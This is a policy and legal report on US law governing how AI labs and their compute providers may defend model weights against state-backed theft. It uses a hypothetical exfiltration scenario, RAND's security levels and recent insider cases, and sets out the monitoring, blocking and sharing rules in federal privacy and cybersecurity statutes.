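# Legal authority to defend private AI infrastructure against state-backed cyberattack

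## The legal problem and an example intrusion

Frontier AI models, the most capable at a given time, run on computers owned by private companies. Foreign states have reasons to break into those computers, whether to copy a model, read what its customers type, or disable it. Most frontier AI labs, the companies that train these models, are American, and so is much of the hardware. American law leaves the defence of a private network mainly to its owner. The government agencies that know most about foreign state hackers have limited authority to work on that network, and the owner may not simply chase an intruder back into the computers the attack came from.

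Legal authority here means permission under the law to take a particular step against an attack, such as reading the traffic, cutting a connection or seizing a server. Different people hold different permissions, and it is an open question whether together they allow an adequate defence against an attacker with a state's money and patience. A "state-backed attacker" is a government unit or a group that a government directs, pays or knowingly shelters.

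### What AI infrastructure is and who owns it

A state would most want to steal a model's weights, the enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND, an American research organisation, defines them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. A thief who copies them can run the model on his own chips, without the lab's filters and monitoring. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, gives this as its reason for guarding them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also notes that their size helps the defender, because nobody can memorise terabytes of weights or pass them on in conversation, and it is hard to move them out of a building unnoticed.

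The know-how behind a model is much harder to contain than its weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that training techniques exist in code, in documents and in people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Rules about servers and networks do little to stop such leaks, so the theft of weights is a better test of those rules.

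Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from an advocacy group, counts as AI infrastructure the models themselves, the data centres, the design and manufacture of chips, and the systems that deliver models to customers, along with the communications lines that connect AI data centres. Chip factories matter little to a break-in. That leaves the weights and three kinds of machinery around them:

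- a training cluster, in which thousands of chips work in step to produce the weights;
- serving systems, which hold copies of the finished weights and answer customers' requests;
- the networks that join the clusters to each other, to the lab's offices and to the internet.

A lab that guards only its training cluster leaves the model copies at its serving sites exposed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* ("inference" means running a finished model) proposes a design for these sites that includes hardware that lets data pass in only one direction.

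All of this machinery is in data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that uses satellite images and permits to track AI computing, defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings with a common hardware owner or operator and with chips specialised for AI. It covers 99 such data centres, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing. The company that uses a site is seldom the only one involved, as the table of the five largest by power shows. The users in the table come from Epoch AI's list of the largest sites.

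| Data centre | Owner | Users | Power for computing (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 |

Only Meta has a site in this group to itself. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic get the vast majority of their computing from cloud companies rather than owning it. Anthropic also rents from SpaceXAI, which trains its own models. There can be more than one layer of renting, since Microsoft, which rents to OpenAI in Atlanta, itself rents from the cloud company CoreWeave elsewhere.

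Usually, the lab owns the weights, its office network and its staff accounts, while a compute provider (a company that owns or runs the data centres and chips) owns the machines that hold the weights. The lab and the provider are linked by a contract. The national security law site Lawfare reports that data centre landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are, so a tenant may not know who shares the building.

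Who must secure what in such a building is still partly a matter of negotiation. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards laboratory, proposes an answer. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft makes security a shared responsibility of operators, tenants and model owners, with more emphasis on operators. The draft is guidance, though Wiley expects that agencies may later write it into government contracts. The split matters for the law of defence because the lab's permission to inspect "its" systems may not cover the hardware underneath, and the compute provider's permission may not cover the lab's data.

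### Who defends which networks

Government agencies defend government and military networks, and private owners defend their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on cyberspace operations describes a dedicated military headquarters that oversees and actively defends the Defense Department's networks. Private companies have no equivalent. An analysis on The Republic of Agora (2025) contrasts this with conventional war, in which the military both deters and fights attackers. After a cyberattack, only selected crimes are investigated, and a company without insurance has to recover on its own. *Data Centers, Telecommunications Networks, and Space-Based Systems* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' testimony to a House subcommittee, treats a private sector "capable of defending itself" as one of the foundations of national cyber resilience.

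Four agencies come up again and again:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's national security systems.
- US Cyber Command, which shares the NSA's base at Fort Meade, Maryland, conducts the military's cyber operations.
- The FBI investigates intrusions as crimes and as foreign espionage.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian federal networks and gives private owners technical help.

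The national plan for responding to cyber incidents divides the work by function. The Department of Homeland Security leads on technical help to the victim, the FBI leads on pursuit of the culprit, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence support. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, an article from the US Army War College, quotes the department's admission that no single agency has all the authorities, capabilities and expertise that a significant incident demands. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) finds that no federal agency is responsible for leading a national response to an attack on AI data centres, and traces this gap to the industry's lack of a critical infrastructure designation. The complaint is mainly about leadership, since the FBI would still open a case and CISA could still send people.

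Unease about using the strongest agencies at home is old. In FCW's *With U.S. cyber policy, clear lanes still hard to come by* (2019), one expert said that intelligence agencies had unique resources but that "nobody wants NSA or Cyber Command" posted at the borders of the American internet. He thought the country had not settled whose job it was. The Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (2026) proposes to let Cyber Command hunt for intruders on key domestic infrastructure, but only in wartime and only on the control systems that run physical equipment. Although the proposal is meant to widen the military's role, at an AI data centre it might at most cover the cooling plant and would exclude the servers that hold the weights.

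### The kinds of law that matter

The main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation or to exceed the authorisation one has. A separate provision forbids knowingly sending code or commands that intentionally cause damage. Lawfare describes the act as the principal legal obstacle to offensive cyber operations by private companies. It applies to the foreign spy and also to an engineer at the lab who breaks into the spy's server to delete a stolen file. The spy will very probably never stand trial, but the engineer lives within reach of American prosecutors.

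Communications privacy law limits who may intercept messages in transit and who may disclose stored messages. It binds companies as well as the police. It matters here because a defender has to look at traffic to notice that model weights are leaving the network, and on a shared or customer-facing system some of that traffic is other people's communications.

Other rules restrict what the military and intelligence agencies may do inside the United States, to keep soldiers out of ordinary policing and keep foreign intelligence collection directed abroad. A foreign attacker who works from a server in the United States benefits from these rules despite having no right to their protection.

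### Authority, protection and capability

Authority is whether someone may legally act. Protection is whether they can be sued or prosecuted for it afterwards. Capability is whether the action would work. Debates about AI security often treat these as one thing, and proposals then offer something defenders already have.

Suppose an engineer at a compute provider sees an unusual flow of data leaving a customer's machines. She has authority to act because the contract allows the provider to cut connections that threaten security. If the flow turns out to be the customer's legitimate backup, the customer may sue over the interruption, and the provider will need to know what protects it from liability. She also needs the capability to detect the flow, which requires a system that measures it.

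The NSA may well recognise the attacker's tools from its work abroad, but that does not give it a general right to monitor the provider's network. CISA has a mandate to help but may lack the staff. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies cites CISA's own assessment of a 40 percent vacancy rate in key mission areas, and judges that the agency is operating at less than half its capacity. A bill that gave CISA wider powers would not fix a staffing shortage.

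Some statutes both authorise an action and give legal protection to those who take it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Sharing Act) authorises companies to monitor networks and share information about threats, and shields them from some of the lawsuits that might follow. Congress let the act lapse in September 2025, and *Securing the Stack* recorded in June 2026 that a temporary extension ran to 30 September 2026.

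### The example intrusion

In this simple hypothetical case, a foreign intelligence service wants a lab's newest model. The model has a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, so the weights take up 1 terabyte. The lab keeps them in an American data centre that it rents from a compute provider.

| Stage | What the intruder does | Whose computers |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Logs in to the lab's network through a contractor's account | The lab's |
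| Movement | Uses that account to reach the systems that hold the weights | The lab's, then the compute provider's |
| Copying | Sends the weights out of the data centre | The compute provider's |
| Relay | Receives them on a server rented inside the United States | A US hosting company's |
| Delivery | Passes them on to the intelligence service | The service's own, abroad |

The entry stage requires no unusual skill. North Korean operatives have got inside Fortune 500 companies by stealing identities and posing as IT workers, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, and *Securing the Stack* notes that no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres. An intruder using a contractor's login is also harder for the defender to recognise, because the first hours of activity look like ordinary work.

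The relay helps the attacker in two ways. The traffic looks to the compute provider like traffic between two American companies, and the nearest visible point in the attack is a computer inside the United States, where the NSA and Cyber Command are most restricted. Renting such a server is not difficult. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify who uses their servers to train AI models, much as banks verify their customers, but Lawfare writes that Washington then lost interest.

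How long the copying takes depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection. File sizes are in bytes and network speeds in bits, with eight bits to the byte:

- Size of the file: 1,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 = 8,000,000,000,000 bits.
- At 100 megabits (100,000,000 bits) a second: 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.
- At 1 gigabit (1,000,000,000 bits) a second: 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

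If the transfer begins at 6 p.m. on a Friday, it finishes shortly after 4 p.m. on Saturday over the slower connection, or by 8:15 p.m. on Friday over the faster one. Any legal step that needs a judge, another company's signature or a decision in Washington must be completed before the transfer ends to stop the theft in progress.

These figures assume a steady transfer rate and no losses in transit. At two bytes per parameter, the times double to about 44 and 4.4 hours. An intruder who finds several routes for sending the data out can shorten these times.

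The defender can make the transfer take longer, and this is one of the few ways the size of the weights helps the lab. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it described early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, so that a theft either takes very long or shows up as unusual traffic. At 10 megabits a second, the same terabyte would take more than nine days. The limit must also cover exits other than the main connection, because IAPS lists covert channels and the separate networks that administrators use to manage the machines as other routes out.

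The 22 hours also cover only the copying. The intruder may have spent weeks inside the lab's network beforehand, and a defender who notices the contractor's account during that time has much longer to ask for help or a court order. Once the complete model has been copied abroad, neither help nor a court order can keep it from the service that took it.

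## How exposed AI labs and data centres are to state attackers

Proposals to widen the government's role usually rest on the claim that a private company cannot hold off a foreign state alone. How true this is depends on how much effort the state makes. A foreign intelligence service might run the example intrusion as one job among hundreds, or it might give the theft several years, a large team and its best undisclosed tools. In a 2024 study of how to protect model weights, RAND built a scale based on this difference, and both the labs and their critics now use it.

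### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from frontier labs, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking a password to an armed break-in. It estimated how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, which correspond to five security levels, SL1 to SL5. It then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it blocks. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

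| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, commercial security tools |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
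| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

A system at SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant for, but at SL5, the highest level, RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system would do so. RAND estimates that the leading states can mount more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but only a handful of SL5 operations. Most state attacks on a lab would therefore be below SL5, although a lab's newest model is the sort of target for which a state might use one of its few SL5 operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years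 on a budget of up to $1 billion.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The list of measures suggests why. Some of the equipment did not exist, such as specialised hardware that would let a model serve customers without exposing its weights. Other measures copy how governments protect their own secrets: guarding a site to top-secret standards, searching for undisclosed software flaws, and protecting staff who handle sensitive material. Very little of this involves legal authority over networks, and a company could get most of it through hiring, construction and intelligence briefings without any change to the anti-hacking laws.

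RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which lengthened the copying in the example intrusion from 22 hours to nine days. Some considered such limits incredibly useful, and others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Because nobody can run a test that would settle these disagreements, the upper levels are best read as organised expert opinion.

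### Where the labs stand

Anthropic's own scale, AI Safety Levels (ASL), covers misuse of a model as well as theft. Anthropic (2026) reports that it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and was able to do so alone at reasonable cost. It warns that the measures it had planned for higher levels might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action", and cites RAND's conclusion about SL5 as an example.

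This was a retreat from an earlier ambition. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critical post written before the change, described Anthropic as the only company that said it wanted to protect its models against states. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains the company's reasoning that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because Anthropic might otherwise fall behind its competitors. RAND expects the higher security levels to make a lab less efficient, so a lab that adopts them alone would be slowed down, whatever powers the government has.

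Other labs have promised less. Google DeepMind said it had reached SL2, and its plans went no higher than SL4. The post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found the SL2 claim believable but the level inadequate. xAI claimed protection against "a motivated non-state actor". OpenAI had named no level, and the post guessed that it was slightly above SL2. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article that covers events up to at least April 2026, gives a higher estimate of roughly SL3 for the frontier companies.

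OpenAI has since said its security programme is designed to protect against threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states", in a statement that Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) reproduces in full. The statement describes the programme's purpose but does not give a security level. Even if the labs are all at SL3, they are one level short of stopping routine state operations and two levels short of stopping the worst case. These ratings come from the companies themselves or from outside observers with limited access, so they could be too high or too low.

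### Work towards level 5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published the most detailed plan for SL5, a draft by Thiergart and colleagues, in March 2026. About 100 people work on the group's technical side, including security engineers from frontier labs, and OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief appear in the draft's acknowledgements. The group wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, mainly buildings, hardware and staff.

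The design puts research and training on a network with no outside connection. The weights sit in smaller enclaves within that network, each in a single building, and a physical limit on bandwidth restricts how much data can leave. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted storage devices. If the limit were 1 megabit a second, the terabyte in the example intrusion would take about 93 days to copy. The limit would work even with no staff awake to respond, and it would need no court order. It would also obstruct the lab's own work, and the authors concede that training a model across several distant sites might become infeasible.

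Current chips do not meet the draft's requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and that commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks at all. Chip makers need years to change this. The draft and the related work are all designs or proposals. RAND's design for serving sites also aims at SL5, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a parallel set of five levels for training know-how, with its own 44 attack routes. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach the top level.

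Sources disagree about how much of SL5 requires the government. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, claims that only the government has the necessary authorities and capabilities, and lists isolated facilities, physical separation and counterintelligence support as things private companies cannot manage independently. Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft, companies would do much of this themselves. A lab's own security chief would certify the building, and the lab would run its own five-tier system of staff clearances. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough, and suggests that adequate vetting may require classified contracts, shared information or new legal authority. The case for needing the government is stronger for counterintelligence, because a lab has no lawful way to obtain a foreign intelligence service's list of recruits.

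Timing may matter more than legal authority. The draft is mainly for labs close to automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If that schedule and the one for constructing SL5 facilities both hold, the models that most need SL5 could arrive before the facilities are ready.

### Insiders and intruders

The clearest proven theft involves an employee. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* describes the indictment of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on its supercomputing data centres. Prosecutors say he uploaded more than 500 confidential files over about a year while secretly working for two Chinese startups, one of them his own. They say he pasted material into a notes application, converted it to PDFs and moved those to his own cloud account, and that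 a colleague scanned his badge at the office so that he would appear to be there.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it. The files covered the design of the machines that train models. The case therefore proves that Ding stole AI know-how for China's benefit, but not that the Chinese state ran the operation or that any model weights were lost.

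The allegations in the OpenAI case have not been proven. CNA's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that the company found a thumb-sized microphone plugged into a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. He is charged with intercepting oral communications and has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

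Suspicion that a foreign state was involved grew and then weakened. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports prosecutors' claim that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors later said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the bail hearing that followed, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on bail and said there was "no spy story" before the court at that point.

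Few intrusions into the labs' systems are publicly known, and those are thinly documented. In 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its AI systems were designed, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly gained the ability to use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Being able to use a model is far less than having a copy of its weights. Neither account attributes the intrusion to a state. The second incident resembles the entry stage of the example intrusion, because both began with a contractor's legitimate access.

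### Distillation and physical attack

A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends a model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The questions come through accounts like any customer's, and the weights never leave the data centre. The Cipher Brief mentions claims that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on ChatGPT's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities.

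The company making these accusations has a commercial interest, but it also holds the account records. The accusations concern Chinese firms, and attributing a firm's conduct to a state requires further evidence. Distillation also transfers only some of a model's abilities, whereas a thief with the weights has the model itself. RAND's experts agreed mainly that nobody knew how feasible such AI-specific attacks were. RAND's SL3 measures include a cap on queries per set of credentials, which is less useful against an attacker with thousands of accounts.

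Press reports in 2026 attributed drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf to Iran. Such strikes can deprive a lab and its customers of the computing power they depend on, although they do not give the attacker a model. Cheaper attacks may also be possible. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, repeats a claim by the company Gladstone AI that attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse data centres. The claim is an assessment of vulnerability, and no publicly known incident of that kind supports it.

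### Whether a state has stolen frontier weights

No government, court or lab has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing news coverage of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Neither leak is known to have been a state operation.

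According to Arnold, Gladstone AI's April 2025 report concluded that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to critical intellectual property at American labs, including model weights. The qualifier "probably" is the report's own. Arnold credits Gladstone with extraordinary inside access, but outsiders cannot check the evidence.

The lack of public reports of a state stealing a model offers little reassurance. RAND says that most advanced, persistent intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had copied a model would have every reason to keep the theft secret, and the lab might too. But there would also be no reports if no theft had taken place, so their absence is not evidence for Gladstone AI's view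 either.

### Military-grade protection or better company security

Arnold, a political scientist, thinks AI labs resemble private nuclear facilities more than ordinary technology companies. He would leave low-risk models unregulated and apply military-grade rules only to the most dangerous ones. Those rules would require government-audited data centres, a new classification system that treats models as state secrets, and federal clearances for staff. His main argument is that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months. He also complains that prosecutions such as Ding's catch spies only after they are inside.

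*AI Security Priorities* makes a different, economic argument that market forces do not reward a company for protecting national security, because much of the benefit goes to other people. A lab whose weights are stolen loses revenue, but the country may face a foreign military with a better model. This is the more persuasive case for government involvement, since it holds even if every lab is competent. But it supports government funding and minimum standards, and has little bearing on whether the NSA should work on a lab's network.

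The known cases point towards more ordinary failures. Ding moved files to his own cloud account for about a year before Google confronted him. According to the complaint described in The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), Alfozan went near the executive conference room nearly a dozen times in a month without authority to use it, and the room had no camera at the time. The group that reached Mythos Preview reportedly used a contractor's access. In each case the company already had the right to restrict the access, inspect the account or install the camera. OpenAI's own search team found the microphone, and the FBI made the arrest under its ordinary powers, without needing a new statute.

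This reply is right about the breaches that have come to light. But clumsy attacks are the ones people notice, so a list of discovered breaches will always make poor basic security look like the main problem. If RAND's experts are right about how much stays hidden, the most skilled state operations would be missing from the list.

Military-grade protection, such as clearances and guarded buildings, makes theft harder but does not always prevent severe breaches. RAND's examples of organisations that suffered such breaches despite heavy spending on security include several American intelligence agencies, as well as Google and Microsoft.

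The factual premise therefore holds for top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND thought no available system was adequate against these, and no lab has shown otherwise. The premise is much less certain for routine state operations. The SL4 measures are demanding, but RAND wrote them for AI companies to carry out themselves, and its warning about needing national security help applies to SL5. A lab at SL2 or SL3 can still do a good deal before a lack of government authority becomes its main problem.

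### Attacks that cyber-defence law would not reach

A law that let the NSA monitor a compute provider's network, or let a lab pursue an intruder abroad, would not have helped against the microphone in OpenAI's conference room or against an engineer who leaves with know-how in memory. Vetting, supervision, employment contracts and ordinary criminal law are the useful tools against insiders.

Distillation also falls largely outside such a law. The lab already controls the accounts and can close them, but it struggles to tell dishonest customers from honest ones. Better intelligence about who is behind an account would help, and the government could share it without accessing the lab's systems. Drones are a matter for air defence and, in the Gulf, for other governments. A chip or power unit that a manufacturer has tampered with arrives as an ordinary purchase, so purchasing rules and inspection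 matter more than powers to respond to a hack.

Changes in cyber-defence law can help most against network intrusions, where someone may still detect the attacker, cut the connection or follow the data. The example intrusion takes place over a network from the contractor's login to the relay server.

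## What a company may do on its own systems: monitoring, blocking and sharing

Federal law permits a company to monitor and block an intruder on its own systems and to warn others. Difficulties arise because the same network carries other people's communications and because the AI lab and its compute provider are separate companies.

Two older privacy statutes set the basic limits. The Wiretap Act of 1968 covers messages in transit, and the Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers messages a service has stored. The 2015 Sharing Act overrides parts of both for security work, but it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

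### Monitoring under the privacy laws

The core provision of the federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept an electronic communication, punishable by up to five years in prison (U.S. Code, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited*, 2023). The ban applies even to the owner of the cable. It is also a crime to pass on the contents of a message knowing that they came from an illegal interception, so a defender who unlawfully taps a line cannot lawfully share what she reads to warn others.

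The exception that matters most to a defender is for communications providers. Their employees may intercept, use and disclose messages on the provider's own facilities in the normal course of their work, if this is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the provider's "rights or property". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, explains the exception in much the same words. Until a 1994 correction, one phrase in the exception mentioned only the transmission of "wire" communications, which carry a voice.

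Because monitoring must be "necessary", a provider may not read everything on its network in case something turns up. The property it protects must also be its own, and the weights in a rented data centre belong to the lab. A compute provider that reads traffic to protect those weights could reasonably argue that security is part of the service it sells, but it would not want to make that argument for the first time in court.

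Consent is a safer basis. Under federal law one party's prior consent is enough, unless the interception has a criminal or wrongful purpose. A lab can require its staff and contractors to consent as a condition of using its network. It is also a party to the messages that customers send to its models, and it can argue that it is a party to whatever an intruder sends to its servers. Some states are stricter. California, where several frontier labs have their headquarters, requires every party's consent before anyone reads a message in transit.

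For the example intrusion, the most useful kind of monitoring is also the least invasive. A provider may record that a communication began or ended, to protect itself or its users from unlawful use of the service. A log of how many bytes each machine sent to each address contains none of the contents, and it would show a terabyte leaving the network. Reading the contents might add little, because a competent thief encrypts the stolen data.

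The Stored Communications Act restricts a provider's disclosure of customer communications much more than its own access to them. The Act's ban on unauthorised access does not apply to conduct that the service's provider has authorised, according to the copy of the statute in *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, a page by the law firm Combs Waterkotte. The U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010) forbids a service open to the public to knowingly divulge the contents of communications it holds in electronic storage. The Code defines electronic storage narrowly, as temporary storage on the way to delivery and backup copies. A second clause extends the ban to companies that store or process data for the public, which describes most compute providers. Customers' prompts fit the idea of a communication well, but it is less clear whether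 model weights do.

Exceptions apply, for example where the sender or the customer consents. PolicyRisk's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2026), a summary of the current statutory section, also notes a limit on giving customer records to government agencies. A provider that knows who rented a suspicious machine therefore needs consent, a legal demand or some other exception before it can give the name to the FBI.

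### The broader permission in the 2015 Sharing Act

Congress wrote the 2015 Sharing Act partly to remove these doubts. Its monitoring clause, in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it prevails where it conflicts with the Wiretap Act. A private company may monitor its own information system for a cybersecurity purpose, and another company's system with that company's written consent. The permission covers all information stored on, processed by or passing through the system. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), to "monitor" means to acquire, identify, scan or possess information, which includes reading its contents.

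The company must have a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting a system, or information on it, from a threat or a vulnerability. If a compute provider used its security tools to study a tenant's research, the permission would not cover that monitoring and the ordinary law would apply. The company does not have to be a communications provider or show that reading the traffic was a necessary part of its service.

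Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*, courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits against a company over monitoring that followed the Act's rules. The Act also supersedes state laws that restrict what it authorises. A lab in California can therefore monitor its network for intruders without checking that everyone communicating over it has consented.

### Who may monitor what in a rented data centre

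The monitoring clause covers an information system "of" the company, and a rented cluster could count as either the lab's or the provider's. The lab installs the software and controls the accounts, while the provider owns the chips, the cables and the separate network that administrators use to manage the machines. Either could dispute the other's claim to the system after a defence went wrong. If each gives the other written consent, it doesn't matter whose system it is.

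| What a defender needs to see | Who may monitor it without consent | What the contract should add |
|---|---|---|
| Logins on the lab's office network | The lab | The lab's consent, if the provider's analysts will also look |
| Programs and files inside the rented machines | Probably the lab; the provider's claim is weaker | Each side's consent to monitoring by the other |
| Hardware and the management network | The provider | The provider's consent to let the lab read the logs |
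| Traffic leaving the building | The provider | The lab's consent to inspection, and a duty on the provider to alert the lab |

The Act requires written consent but no particular form, so a standing clause in the lease should be enough. If the provider rents the machines from another company, as Microsoft does from CoreWeave, the consent must come from the company that owns them.

If a provider lets one tenant's analysts inspect the network in a shared building, the analysts will also see other tenants' traffic, and some of those tenants may be competitors. The Act would allow this, since the provider is consenting to the monitoring of its own system, but the provider's contracts with the other tenants may well forbid it.

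The Act bars any lawsuit over authorised monitoring, but it also preserves contracts, so a provider's promise not to inspect a tenant's data remains binding. If the provider broke that promise, the tenant would argue that its claim concerned the contract, not the Act. The provider would reply that a bar on every "cause of action" includes claims for breach of contract. The wording gives some support to both arguments, so a provider cannot be sure the Act would excuse a broken promise. A provider that wants to inspect traffic in an emergency should therefore reserve the right to do so in every lease.

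### Blocking and the missing lawsuit protection

The Act defines a defensive measure as an action or device that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat. A company may use one on its own system to protect its own rights or property. With another company's written consent, it may use one on that company's system to protect that company's rights or property. In the example intrusion, the lab could disable the contractor's account, and the provider could cut the outgoing connection or slow it sharply.

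A company hardly needs a statute to block activity on its own equipment, since the owner of a network could always lock an account. The Act helps more in less clear-cut cases, such as a filter that must read messages to decide which ones to stop.

The definition excludes any measure that destroys, substantially harms or gives unauthorised access to someone else's system or information, or makes it unusable, without their consent. This mainly rules out breaking into the attacker's computers, but it can also rule out actions inside the data centre. Suppose the provider shuts down a row of its own machines in the middle of a training run and the lab loses two days of unsaved work. Because the lab owned that information, the shutdown may not count as a defensive measure unless the lab consented. The lab has the same problem if it wipes the built-in software of a compromised machine and leaves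 the provider's hardware unusable.

Even a defensive measure that meets the Act's definition carries some legal risk, because the Act's protection from lawsuits covers monitoring and sharing or receiving threat information but does not mention defensive measures. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a two-page briefing for Congress, lists "implementing protective actions" among the protected activities, but the text of the liability section does not support this.

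There is good reason to treat blocking differently from monitoring, because blocking can halt a stranger's business, while monitoring copies information and leaves the original in place. If the law gave defenders immunity for blocking, the stranger would bear the losses from their mistakes, and defenders would have less reason to check before acting. Without immunity, however, the response may be delayed because the person who sees the alarm may feel she has to call a lawyer before acting. In the example intrusion, the whole copy may take only 2.2 hours.

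Consider again the provider's engineer who cuts off a customer's legitimate backup because it looks like theft. The Act authorises her to block a suspected threat, and that should help against a claim that she broke some other statute. The customer can still sue for breach of contract or negligence. Her employer's best protection is the contract with that customer, which should therefore settle:

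- which measures the provider may take at once, such as cutting a connection, and which need the lab's agreement, such as stopping machines during training;
- how much unexpected outgoing data is enough to justify them;
- who at each company can decide at any hour;
- who pays if the alarm was false.

A contract between the lab and its provider can supply most of what the Act leaves out, because those two companies are the most likely to suffer from a mistaken block. The lab's customers are not party to that contract, so the lab also needs terms with them that allow for security interruptions in case the provider cuts off a serving site.

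### What a company may share, and with whom

The Act lets a company share defensive measures and cyber threat indicators with other companies and with the federal government. An indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several listed things, including suspicious probing of a network, a method of defeating a security control, a software flaw, the commands an attacker uses to operate a machine remotely, and the harm an incident has caused. A description of the stolen information also counts. The lab could tell others that an intruder is copying a model's weights, and give the address of the server receiving them, without revealing anything about how the model works.

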